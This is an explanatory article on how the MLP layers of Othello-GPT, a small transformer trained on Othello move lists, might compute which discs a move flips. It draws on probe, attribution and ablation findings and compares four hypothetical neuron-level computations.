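# How MLP layers in Othello-playing transformers could compute which discs a move flips

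## Othello-GPT and how its internal board is read

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to test whether a network that learns only to continue sequences also learns to represent the process that produced them. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet the colour of almost every disc can be read from its internal activations at almost any point in a game. A single move in Othello can flip discs several squares away, so a network that tracks the board must compute which discs each move flips. Much of the evidence places this calculation in the network's MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of simple units that alternate with attention), but nobody has yet shown in full how they do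 it.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, share an 8 × 8 board. Most studies label the rows A to H and the columns 0 to 7, so B4 is directly below A4. Li and colleagues number the columns from 1, so their C4 is C3 in later work. The game starts with white discs on D3 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E3, and Black moves first.

A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square. The move is legal only if it traps at least one opponent disc in a straight line, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. Every trapped disc then flips to the mover's colour. A ray is the line of squares extending from the played square in one of the eight directions. The run is the unbroken line of opponent discs on a ray, starting next to the played square, and the anchor is the mover's own disc just beyond the run. Without an anchor, nothing on that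 ray flips.

Suppose Black opens with C3. The square directly below, D3, is white, and the next one down, E3, is black. D3 is a run of one white disc anchored by E3, so it turns black. White replies with C4. The black disc on D4 is now between C4 and the white disc on E4, so it turns white. White's new disc also touches black discs on C3 and D3, but the squares beyond them (C2 and E2) are empty, so those two discs stay black.

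A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. In games of random legal moves, each move flips 2.2 discs on average, according to *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026).

### The network

The network receives each game as a sequence of tokens, one per move. Li and colleagues used a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The version described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) has a 61st token for a pass, though its input games contain no passes. The network takes in up to 59 moves and, after each, assigns a probability to every possible next move.

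Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. These games involve no strategy, so the best prediction gives every legal move equal probability. On games it had not seen, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. A version trained on human championship games made far more errors (5.17%). Research on how the network computes flips uses the model trained on random games.

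That model has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads followed by one MLP layer of 2,048 neurons. Cao and colleagues put its size at 25.3 million parameters. Each neuron has 512 input weights and 512 output weights, so the 16,384 neurons account for about 16.8 million parameters, two thirds of the network.

For every move in the sequence the network keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the move token and its place in the sequence, and every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two updates, given here with the dependence on earlier moves made explicit:

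$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Att}_l^h\left(x_{\le t}^{l}\right)$$

$$x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}_l\left(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}}\right)$$

Here *t* is the move position, *l* the layer and *h* the attention head. In the first update each head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at this move and the moves before it, and adds a linear transformation of that mix to the current vector. The second update involves one position only. Whatever an MLP layer uses about earlier moves, attention must therefore already have brought to the current position. (The network also rescales the vector before each step, which the equations leave out.)

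Inside the MLP layer, the neurons work side by side:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_l(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{2048} \mathrm{GELU}\left(w_i^{\mathrm{in}} \cdot x + b_i\right) w_i^{\mathrm{out}} + c$$

A neuron reads from the residual stream by taking the dot product of the stream with its input weights and adding a constant. The GELU function turns this sum into the neuron's activation. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero, with a minimum output of about −0.17. The neuron then writes to the residual stream by adding its output weights multiplied by the activation. A strongly active neuron therefore always pushes the stream in the same direction, by varying amounts. Researchers label neurons by layer and number, counting layers from 0, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in layer 1.

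### Finding the board with linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a known fact from the residual stream vector *x* while the network stays frozen. To predict the state of one square, it computes softmax(*Wx*), where *W* contains one 512-number direction for each of three labels. The probe has no hidden layer and can do little computation of its own, so a high score suggests that the stream already encodes the fact along fixed directions.

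Li and colleagues used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the answers wrong at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, which suggested a nonlinear representation. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, then noticed neurons that fired on every other move, and tried labelling the discs by player instead of by colour. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was enough. Nanda and colleagues measured accuracies above 99% in the later layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reached 99.5% on their own eight-layer network, compared with about 75% for linear probes using the black and white labels.

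Some of that accuracy requires no information about flips, since many discs still have the colour they were placed with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this share with a linear probe that receives only the record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips. This probe scores 76.8% on black/white/empty, slightly better than the 74.5% of a probe on the network's activations. On mine/yours/empty, the placement record gives 80.8% and the activations give 98.6%. That difference of about 18 points comes from information about the board that accounts for flips.

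A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe direction to the residual stream to change the apparent owner of one disc. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edited network averaged 0.10 errors per position (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed), compared with 2.72 without the edit, so the network does use these directions. They also seem to be the only linear record of the board, at least late in the network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed these directions from the stream after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy fell to 33%, the level of a random guess among three labels.

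### What "mine" and "yours" mean

After a move, "mine" are the discs of the player who moves next, and "yours" (many authors write "theirs") are the discs of the player who has just moved. The two moves from the example above give these labels:

| Square | Start (Black to move) | After Black's C3 (White to move) | After White's C4 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | empty | black, yours | black, mine |
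| C4 | empty | empty | white, yours |
| D3 | white, yours | black, yours (flipped) | black, mine |
| D4 | black, mine | black, yours | white, yours (flipped) |
| E3 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours |

E3 and E4 never flip, so their labels change with every move as the player to move changes. D3 flips on the first move and D4 on the second. Each keeps its label on that move because its colour and the player to move both change. Because the player to move alternates, the direction that represents "black" on one move represents "white" on the next, which is why linear probes for black and white did so badly.

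A flipped disc keeps its label from one move to the next, but its label has to change across the layers at a single move position. When the network processes White's C4, it already represents the board from the point of view of Black, who moves next. D4 was black until this move, so the old board, seen from Black's side, has D4 as "mine" and the anchor E4 as "yours". To get the new board right, the network has to change D4 from "mine" to "yours". Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, states his candidate flipping rules from this within-move view, as a line of "mine" discs that ends at a disc already marked "yours".

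Not every paper words the convention this way, but they agree on the substance. Nanda and colleagues use the term "current player" and count black discs as "mine" on odd timesteps. This suggests they mean the player about to move rather than the one who has just moved, because Black moves first and is to move on odd steps whether one counts token positions from 0 or upcoming moves from 1. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, explicitly give the reason that it is Black's turn on odd timesteps. Their labels are CURRENT and OPPONENT. Hazineh and colleagues use "my" for the colour to play and "their" for the colour that has just played. Their summary of the rules has White moving first, unlike the other papers, but this doesn't affect the labels, which depend only on whose turn it is.

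The move lists do not mark passes. After a pass, the same colour moves twice in a row, so you can no longer work out whose turn it is from whether the position is odd or even. Cao and colleagues therefore replay each game to find the player to move, and they exclude positions next to a pass from their analysis of single flips. A probe with labels based only on odd and even timesteps would have "mine" and "yours" swapped from the first pass until the next one.

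### Tracing the board back to neurons

A neuron's input and output weights are vectors of the same length as a probe direction, so they can be compared with it directly, usually by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for no relation, −1 for opposites). Projecting input weights onto probe directions suggests which facts about the board make the neuron fire, and projecting output weights suggests which facts it changes. Nanda found that the input weights of L5N1393 line up with "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine". C0 is a legal move in this pattern, with D1 as the run and E2 as the anchor. Singh and colleagues automated this method with five sets of directions. Three represent the state of a square, one represents whether the latest move flipped the disc there, and one represents whether that move was played on the square. They kept the matches more than two standard deviations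 from the mean.

Such readings are suggestive at best. Nanda reports that the output weights of some striking layer 3 neurons have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the probe directions. This is well above chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have a similarity of around 0.035. But the square of 0.3 is 0.09, so a single probe direction accounts for only 9% of the squared length of such a neuron's output vector, and the rest may serve some other purpose.

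Direct attribution splits a linear probe's reading into contributions from each head, MLP layer or neuron. This works because the residual stream is a sum of their outputs and the token and position embeddings, and a linear probe's reading of a sum equals the sum of its readings of the parts. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* applies the method to C4 at one early move, where the reading of that square shifts to "theirs" in layer 1. Along the direction "C4 is mine", the stream entering the layer contributes −0.07, the layer's attention +0.19 and its MLP −0.77. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. Nearly all of the negative contribution therefore comes from the MLP layer, and researchers can divide that layer's contribution among its 2,048 neurons. Direct attribution assigns no contribution to a neuron that acts only by switching on neurons in later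 layers.

Researchers test whether a neuron matters by switching it off and measuring how much worse the network performs. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over many positions. This removes the neuron's information about the current game but keeps its average contribution, which later layers may rely on. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Maar also ran the reverse test, ablating every neuron except a chosen few to see whether those few were enough. A small drop in performance after ablation is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing. Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and Nanda saw signs that this had left it with backup components that compensate for missing ones.

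## The flipping rule as logic, and the ways an MLP could compute it

To see how MLP neurons could work out flips, it helps to write the rule as a list of yes-or-no conditions on single squares.

### The rule

Let *p* be the square of the latest move and *d* one of the eight directions, written as a single step (for example, one row up and one column left). Then *p* + *d* is the first square on the ray, *p* + 2*d* the second, and so on. *O* stands for the squares that hold the opponent's discs before the move, and *M* for those that hold the mover's. On this ray, exactly the discs from *p* + *d* to *p* + *nd* flip if and only if

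$$p+kd \in O \ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,n \quad\text{and}\quad p+(n+1)d \in M$$

The run length *n* is between one and six, because a line has at most eight squares and the new disc and the anchor take up two of them. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* forbid players from skipping over a disc of their own to reach opponent discs further along, and require them to flip every disc that the move outflanks.

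For example, suppose C2 belongs to the mover, D3 and E4 belong to the opponent, and the mover plays F5. Then *p* is F5, *d* is one row up and one column left, and *n* is 2. Both conditions hold, so D3 and E4 flip. In the network's labels after the move, C2 is "yours", and D3 and E4 are "mine" until the network updates them.

A disc flips if the condition holds on any ray through it. Only one ray from the played square can pass through a given disc, and the first square on that ray without an opponent disc determines the run length. So for any one move, at most one combination of *p*, *d* and *n* can flip a particular disc. This suits an MLP, which adds up the outputs of its neurons, because with one neuron per combination, no two neurons would flip the same disc at once.

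### Counting the patterns

Each combination of *p*, *d* and *n* is a pattern, a stretch of at least three squares with a new disc at one end and an anchor at the other. A row of eight squares contains six stretches of three squares, five of four, and so on down to one of eight, for a total of 21. The new disc can be at either end, so each row has 42 patterns, and the eight rows and eight columns together have 672.

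Diagonals of eight, seven, six, five, four and three squares contain 21, 15, 10, 6, 3 and 1 stretches respectively. Each orientation has one diagonal of eight squares and two of each shorter length, which gives 21 + 2 × 35 = 91 stretches. Multiplying by two orientations and two possible ends gives 364, which brings the total for the board to 1,036.

Nobody plays on the four centre squares, each of which would start 19 patterns. Leaving out these 76 patterns gives 960 that can occur.

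| Discs in the run | Rows and columns | Diagonals | All patterns | Without centre starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 144 | 336 | 304 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 260 | 228 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 192 | 180 |
| 4 | 96 | 36 | 132 | 132 |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 672 | 364 | 1,036 | 960 |

The number of patterns that can flip a disc varies widely by square. Of the 960 patterns, 81 can flip a disc on D3, one of the centre squares. Only 12, all along the top row, can flip a disc on A1, next to the corner square A0, and none can flip a disc in a corner.

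### Legal moves and flips use the same patterns

*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for training transformers on variants of Othello, defines each game by a starting board and two rules. The validation rule maps a board to its legal moves, and the update rule maps a board and a move to the next board. In standard Othello, both rules depend on the same 960 patterns. For example, a move to F5 is legal if at least one pattern starting there is complete, and the complete patterns starting there determine which discs the move flips.

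The labels differ, however, because the player to move changes in between:

| Square | Before the move: is F5 legal? | After the move: do D3 and E4 flip? |
|---|---|---|
| F5 | empty | just played |
| E4 | yours | mine |
| D3 | yours | mine |
| C2 | mine | yours |

A neuron that finds legal moves is therefore easy to mistake for one that computes which discs a move flips. Cao and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' finding that neurons for the flanking condition (a run with an anchor) are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. A line pattern in a neuron's input weights doesn't by itself show what the neuron is for. A neuron that is active only when F5 is empty can help predict the next move, but it can't compute the flips for a move on F5. To do that, it would have to be active when F5 has just been played, or at least when F5 is occupied.

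### One neuron for one pattern

The neurons described below are constructions that show what an MLP layer could do. Nobody has found these exact weights in the trained network. The constructions also assume that the residual stream represents each condition as exactly 0 or 1, but the real network's values are less clean.

For the example, one neuron is enough. Give it four inputs with equal weight and a constant that only the full set can overcome:

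$$a = \mathrm{GELU}\big(10\,([\text{C2 yours}]+[\text{D3 mine}]+[\text{E4 mine}]+[\text{F5 just played}]-3.5)\big)$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. When all four are true, the expression inside the GELU is 5, and the neuron's activation is also about 5. When three are true, the expression is −5, and the activation is practically zero. The factor of 10 matters because GELU has no sharp threshold. Without it, the activations would be about 0.35 and −0.15, so the neuron would have a small effect in the wrong direction when one statement was false.

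The output weights point towards "yours" and away from "mine" for both D3 and E4, so one active neuron flips the whole run.

The condition on F5 has to be "just played", not merely "yours". Suppose the mover already held C2 and F5, the opponent holds D3 and E4, and the mover has just played somewhere else on the board. Nothing on this diagonal flips, because under World Othello Federation rules a move can outflank only discs directly in line with the new disc. This position can arise when a player gains F5 by flipping it along another line, which leaves D3 and E4 between two of that player's discs without flipping them.

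The four squares have the same colours in the standing sandwich as they do just after a move on F5, before any discs are flipped. A neuron that reads only colours would fire in both cases, and in the standing sandwich it would fire after every move by that player until one of the four discs changed. Reading the rest of the board does not always solve the problem, because a board can contain two sandwiches with different end discs, and which of them flips depends on which end disc is new. The board alone therefore does not determine the flips, and the network also has to use the latest move.

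D3 and E4 flip whether the new disc is on F5 with C2 already in place or on C2 with F5 already in place, so one neuron can handle both moves. It reads all four colours (C2 and F5 "yours", D3 and E4 "mine") plus "C2 just played" and "F5 just played", with a constant of −4.5. At most one of the last two can be true. If all four colours match but neither end was just played, the inputs sum to 4, which is below the threshold. A new disc at either end brings the sum to 5. This halves the number of neurons needed for the whole board from 1,036 to 518, about a quarter of one MLP layer. It works only if the residual stream already marks the new disc as "yours".

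### Pooling several starting squares

A neuron could also cover several moves on the same side of the flipped discs. If C2 is the anchor, the mover can flip D3 and E4 by playing F5, or G6 if the opponent has a disc on F5, or H7 if the opponent has discs on F5 and G6. Trained neurons may well do something like this, since L1N1411 appears to read this same diagonal.

The simplest pooled neuron keeps the three inputs for C2, D3 and E4 and the constant of −3.5, and adds "just played" inputs for F5, G6 and H7. It fires wrongly when the mover plays G6 while F5 is empty. Such a move is legal only if it flips discs along another line, and D3 and E4 should not flip with F5 empty. But the active inputs still sum to 4, which exceeds 3.5, so the neuron marks both discs as flipped.

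An extra input weight of −1 on "F5 is empty" fixes this. It lowers the sum to 3 in the bad case and has no effect when F5 is the square just played, since F5 is then no longer empty. A similar penalty for an empty G6 doesn't work. Nothing should flip if the mover plays H7 while G6 is empty, but the penalty would also switch the neuron off after ordinary moves on F5, when G6 is often empty. The neuron also misfires if F5 holds one of the mover's own discs and the new disc is on G6 or H7.

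Unequal weights solve all of these cases at once. Give weight 2 to each of "C2 yours", "D3 mine" and "E4 mine", and weight 1 to each of "F5 mine" and "G6 mine". Then give "F5 just played" weight 3, "G6 just played" weight 2 and "H7 just played" weight 1, with a constant of −8.5. If C2, D3 and E4 are as required, the sums before the constant are:

| Latest move | F5 and G6 | Sum | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
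| F5 | G6 not "mine" | 9 | fires |
| F5 | G6 "mine" | 10 | fires |
| G6 | F5 "mine" | 9 | fires |
| G6 | F5 empty or "yours" | 8 | silent |
| H7 | both "mine" | 9 | fires |
| H7 | only one "mine" | 8 | silent |
| Elsewhere | both "mine" | 8 | silent |
| Elsewhere | F5 "yours" (standing sandwich) | 6 or 7 | silent |

If one of the conditions on C2, D3 and E4 fails, the sum is at most 8, so the neuron stays silent.

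This precision makes the neuron less robust. In both designs the sum clears the threshold by at least 0.5, but the pooled neuron has larger weights, which also amplify any noise in its inputs. The margin divided by the length of the weight vector falls from 0.25 for the single-pattern neuron to about 0.09 for the pooled one. Pooling also limits what the neuron can write. It can safely mark D3, E4 and F5 as "yours", because F5 ends up "yours" in all three cases, as either a new disc or a flipped one. But G6 may be empty after a move on F5, so the flip on G6 after a move on H7 needs another neuron.

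### Why an MLP needs a copy of the rule for every place

A person learns the flipping rule once and applies it anywhere on the board. An ordinary program can do much the same by storing the board as 64 bits and shifting them all at once, so that one instruction compares every square with its neighbour.

An MLP layer has no such operation. "D3 is mine" and "D4 is mine" are different directions in the residual stream, and each neuron has a separate weight for each. The architecture doesn't link the weights of a neuron for C2 to F5 with those of a neuron for C3 to F6, the same diagonal shifted one column right. Training has to find the second neuron separately, from games in which that pattern occurs. The same MLP does run at every move position, so a rule for one line works on that line at both move 10 and move 50.

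The network could instead describe the board relative to the new disc and then apply one general rule, but this translation takes many neurons. For example, to compute the relative fact "the disc two steps up and to the left of the new one is mine", an MLP needs a neuron for "F5 just played and D3 mine", another for "G6 just played and E4 mine", and so on for every possible starting square. There are 960 pairings of a played square with a square that could be in its run, one for each pattern, and another 960 pairings of a played square with a possible anchor.

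After that, the general rule takes only 48 neurons, one for each combination of eight directions and six run lengths. But its result is also relative to the move ("the disc two steps up and to the left flips"), and converting it back to squares such as D3 or E4 takes another 960. The total is 2,928 neurons over three layers, while a plain list of patterns needs 960 in one layer. A translation that uses fewer neurons may exist, and nobody seems to have proved a minimum. On these counts, the general rule has no obvious advantage for a network of this kind, so finding many separate local rules in one would not be a sign of poor training.

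### Four candidate computations

An MLP could use these parts in the four ways described below, which differ in how many layers they need and in what researchers would find inside a model that used them. The layer and neuron counts assume that, when the calculation begins, the residual stream already holds the correct board from before the latest move, with that move marked.

The network could walk along the ray, checking one square per layer. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Dumb7Fill* page describes the equivalent method for sliding chess pieces. The program shifts the set of pieces one square in a chosen direction, keeps only those that land on open squares, and repeats this up to seven times. According to the wiki's *Othello* page, the method is suitable for finding Othello moves, with a player's own discs as the starting points and the opponent's discs as the squares the search may cross.

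For flips, the quickest version sends signals from both ends. In the example, the first layer would record that F5 is new and its neighbor E4 is "mine", and that C2 is "yours" and its neighbor D3 is "mine". The second layer would combine the two signals and flip both discs. A run of *n* discs needs *n* layers, since a signal from one end has to cross *n* − 1 discs before the last disc can flip. If one signal had to travel to the anchor and back, it would need 2*n* − 1 layers, or nine for a run of five, and the network has only eight.

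A disc could be part of a run in 336 combinations of square and direction. With three neurons per combination, one for each of the two signals and one for the flip, the walk uses at most 1,008 neurons per layer, and each layer needs its own set.

If the network works by walking, long runs should flip in later layers than short ones, and partial signals should appear even where nothing flips. For example, if C2 were empty, the network would still record that an unbroken line of "mine" discs leads from F5 to D3.

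**Looking up whole patterns.** One layer could contain a neuron for every pattern, like the first neuron built above. This takes 960 neurons, or 518 if each neuron covers both ends, and either number fits into a layer of 2,048. Every disc in a run would flip in the same layer, whatever the run's length. Changing any one square on the line would switch the neuron off, and ablating a neuron would damage only the pattern or patterns it covers. The drawback is that the network doesn't have a finished previous board to start from. A lookup in an early layer would work on partly wrong colours, so the network might need to repeat it later.

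**Joining part-segments.** The network could find short stretches first and then combine them. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kogge-Stone Algorithm* describes such a method, adapted from a circuit for adding binary numbers. Its first step moves the search forward one square and records which pairs of neighbouring squares are both open. The second step can then jump two squares and the third four, so three steps cover seven squares. For one direction on a chessboard, the wiki counts 14 operations with this method and 19 with walking one square at a time.

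An MLP that carries signals from both ends and combines them in a final layer would need 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 layers for runs of one to six discs, respectively. It would use the same neurons as the walk plus at most 130 per layer for the stretches, so about 1,140 at most. If a model works this way, researchers should find neurons or directions for facts such as "D3 and E4 are both mine", which are active regardless of where the latest move was and which neither walking nor lookup needs.

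Early neurons could apply crude rules that check only part of the pattern, and later layers could correct the mistakes. For example, an early neuron could apply the rule "F5 was just played and E4 is mine, so E4 flips", which ignores the anchor. A later neuron could detect that D3 is empty and change E4 back to "mine".

Partial rules can be more accurate than they seem because every game in the training data is legal. A legal move flips at least one disc next to the square played, so if E4 is the only opponent disc next to F5, a move at F5 must flip it, and no neuron needs to check for the anchor. One rule for each playable square and each direction with room for an anchor makes 304 neurons, plus correcting neurons, whose number depends on how crude the first rules are. If this candidate is right, the network should sometimes mark a disc as flipped and later reverse that, and these mistakes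 should occur where the partial condition is true and the full one is false. Ablating a single neuron should have little effect if many rules overlap.

| Candidate | Layers for a run of *n* discs | Neurons | What researchers should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | *n* | up to 1,008 per layer | Long runs flip later; signals along lines without an anchor |
| Lookup | 1 | 960, or 518 if two-ended | Whole run flips at once; neurons that need every square on the line |
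| Joining | 1 to 4 | up to about 1,140 per layer | Long runs flip slightly later; facts about stretches, whatever the latest move |
| Crude rules | no fixed number | 304 plus corrections | Early false flips that later layers undo |

Walking and joining are hard to tell apart on short runs because both need the same number of layers for runs of up to three discs. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* reports an average of 2.2 flipped discs per move. Each move flips at least one run, so the average run can't be longer than 2.2 discs. At least 60% of runs therefore have three discs or fewer, and the true share is probably much higher. An experiment that averages over all flips would mostly measure cases that can't distinguish the two. Runs of four or more discs would distinguish them, but the network may handle these runs worse simply because they are rare.

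A network could also combine these methods. It might look up runs of one or two discs in a single layer and build longer ones in stages, or use crude rules in early layers and exact ones in later layers. Training only favours predicting legal moves well, so it doesn't push the network towards a single method.

Setting a transformer's weights by hand, or generating them from a program, could test whether a candidate method works in a complete network. Nobody seems to have published such a network for Othello, though the tools exist. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. The language can express loops, which would suit a walk along a ray, and the compiler can target Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Othello-GPT has different weights in each layer, so it would have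 to learn each step of the walk separately. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* sets out to build a transformer that computes a cryptographic hash, which takes far more steps than flipping a line of discs. A hand-built Othello network would show that a method is possible at this size, but finding out whether the trained network uses that method would still require measurements on the trained network.

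## The board the MLP starts from

All four candidate computations assume that the residual stream already holds the correct board from before the latest move. An ordinary Othello program has that board because it keeps one in memory and updates it after every move. A transformer has no such memory, which is also why a single component can't do all the flipping.

### Why one flip calculator is not enough

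The argument has four premises:

1. Which discs a move flips depends on the colours on the board just before that move.
2. Those colours depend on which discs earlier moves flipped.
3. Attention can read earlier positions only as they stand at the same depth. At move 20, layer 3 can read what layers 0 to 2 computed at move 19, but not what layer 3 or any later layer computes there.
4. A game has up to 60 moves, and the network has 8 layers.

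The network can't build the board by applying each move's flips to the previous board, because that would take as many layers as the longest game has moves. Nanda and colleagues made this point in 2023, describing the flipped discs as the difference between one board and the next. If the MLP in layer 3 did all the flipping, for example, it would need the board after move 19 to work out the flips for move 20. The same MLP produces that board at move 19, but the first component that can read it at move 20 is the attention in layer 4, which is too late. The same problem arises whichever layer does the flipping, and each additional copy of the MLP in a later layer would get the network only one move further.

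Finished boards from earlier moves also become available too late to help. Cao and colleagues' board probe is 99.40% accurate after layer 5 and stays level, at 99.48% after layer 6 and 99.43% after layer 7. Layer 6 is therefore the first layer that can read finished boards from earlier moves, and by then the board at the current move is finished too.

A recurrent network doesn't have this problem. According to *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking chess positions from lists of moves, recurrent models compress the history into a hidden state and update it with each new move, while a transformer can go back to all the earlier moves at every step. Othello-GPT can't pass a fully computed board from one move to the next, but it can attend to many earlier positions in the sequence at once.

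### What the argument leaves open

The third and fourth premises are facts about the architecture. The first two are true of the exact board but restrict the network less than they seem to.

The network is limited by the longest chain of flips that depend on each other, which can be much shorter than the one link per move that the second premise suggests. In one opening, Black plays C3 and White replies with C4, flipping D4 against the anchor E4. Black's move could not have changed either of those discs, since D4 was already black and E4 is not in line with C3. The network can therefore work out the flips for both moves in the same layer. If Black then plays C5, D4 turns black again, with E3 as the anchor. That flip depends on White having just flipped D4, so it adds a link to the chain.

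Many discs also still have the colour they were placed with. A flip depends only on the discs along one line, so a mistake elsewhere on the board doesn't affect it.

Although the third premise rules out reading finished boards, a layer can still read unfinished ones. At move 20, for example, layer 3 can read a draft of the board at every earlier move and use these drafts to improve its own. Several layers would then need the flipping rules, and each would apply them to a better draft than the layer before it. The first layers would correctly compute the flips at the start of a chain, and later layers would correctly compute those further along. The network has room for this, since a full set of patterns takes 518 two-ended neurons, and a copy in all eight layers would take 4,144, about a quarter of the network's MLP neurons.

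Finishing one part of the board before the rest, such as the upper half first, seems a poor use of the network's neurons, because those reserved for one half would go unused while play stayed in the other. Many lines also cross from one half to the other, so neither half could be finished alone.

The drafts are already fairly good in the first layers. The probes of Nanda and colleagues are 90.9% accurate after layer 0, and 94.8%, 97.2%, 98.3% and 99% accurate after the next four layers. On a 64-square board, that is about 5.8 wrong squares after layer 0, then 3.3, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6. A move flips about 2.2 discs on average, so a board that was correct except for the latest flips would have about 2.2 wrong squares. The drafts after layers 0 and 1 have more than that, so they must have other errors too. The draft after layer 2 has fewer, so it must already include at least some of the latest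 flips.

Some evidence also suggests that later positions rely on computation done at earlier ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a normal Othello network with a "myopic" one, in which training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction at that position. The myopic network represented the board much less clearly and never predicted moves as well, as one would expect if earlier positions normally prepare information for later ones. But its training was also much less stable, which could account for part of the gap. Both networks were smaller than Othello-GPT, with six layers each. The paper also tries to measure, for each square, how much of the board representation develops because it helps later predictions, but the results were noisy and varied with the position in the game.

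### Heads that attend to one player's moves

An MLP layer takes input only from the current sequence position, so attention has to bring in the draft of the board. The easiest part of the draft to compute is which squares are empty. Once someone plays on a square, it stays occupied, so the network only has to collect the moves so far. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of layer 0, before any MLP had run.

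Colours are harder, and here the heads divide the work by player. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every other move. Hazineh and colleagues sorted all the heads of their eight-layer network by type. Their "mine" heads attend to moves by the player about to move, and their "theirs" heads to moves by the player who has just moved:

| Layer (from 0) | "Mine" heads | "Theirs" heads | Other heads |
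|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 25.0% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 37.5% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 10.2% | 11.5% | 78.3% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 26.5% | 73.4% |

Hazineh and colleagues write that the first four layers contain only these two types, which doesn't match their own figures for layers 0 and 1. The drop after layer 5 is clear either way, and it occurs where the board probe of Cao and colleagues levels off. In layers 6 and 7, more than a quarter of the heads attend to the first move of the game instead. Cao and colleagues call that position an attention sink, meaning a position heads can attend to when they have no information to retrieve. The vector there has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at every other position.

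This division is useful because discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". A disc that keeps its colour changes label with every move, so a label from one move ago has to be swapped and a label from two moves ago does not. A head applies the same linear transformation to everything it reads, so it can't swap the labels for some moves and keep them for others. Heads that read only moves an odd number of steps back can always swap the labels, and heads that read only moves an even number of steps back, counting the current move as zero, can always keep them. In a game without passes, the first group are the "mine" heads and the second are the "theirs" heads, which Maar calls "yours" heads.

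### Maar's previous-colour circuit

Maar proposed in February 2025 that these heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, which leaves the MLP to place the new disc and flip the captured ones. He calls this the previous colour circuit.

Maar found that the heads' attention patterns hardly change from game to game, so the heads don't pick out the moves that matter to a particular disc. The average variance over 200 games was 0.0007, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026, where each head's attention weights add up to 1. Most heads also give less weight to moves further back. Hazineh and colleagues found that heads in early layers attend to the whole game, while those in later layers attend only to the most recent moves.

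With fixed patterns, a head can't give more attention to the move that last flipped a disc. The extra weight has to come from what the head reads there. The residual stream contains a direction for "this disc was flipped by this move", and Maar found that this direction has the largest effect on the colour the heads write. In simplified form, the proposal for a single disc at move *t* is

$$S_t=\sum_{s<t} a_{t-s}\,(-1)^{t-s}\,\big(u_s+\beta f_s\big)$$

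Here *u* is +1 if the draft at move *s* labels the disc "yours" and −1 if it labels it "mine", and *f* is 1 if the draft marks the disc as flipped by that move and 0 otherwise. The weight *a* gets smaller with distance, the factor (−1)^(*t*−*s*) swaps the labels when *t*−*s* is odd, and β is the extra weight given to a flip. Attention writes "yours" if the sum is positive and "mine" if it is negative.

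A disc that has not changed for a long time gets its colour from many earlier drafts, so one wrong draft makes little difference. When a disc has just changed, most earlier drafts are out of date, and the extra weight on the flip has to outweigh them.

Maar illustrates this with D3 at position 19 of one game, where White has just moved. Black had flipped D3 at position 16, and it was still black when White moved, but the draft at position 18 wrongly represented it as white. The stream entering layer 1 at position 19 also represented D3 as white ("yours" at this position). Layer 1's attention changed it to "mine" (black). Direct attribution supports the explanation that this change came from the flip at position 16.

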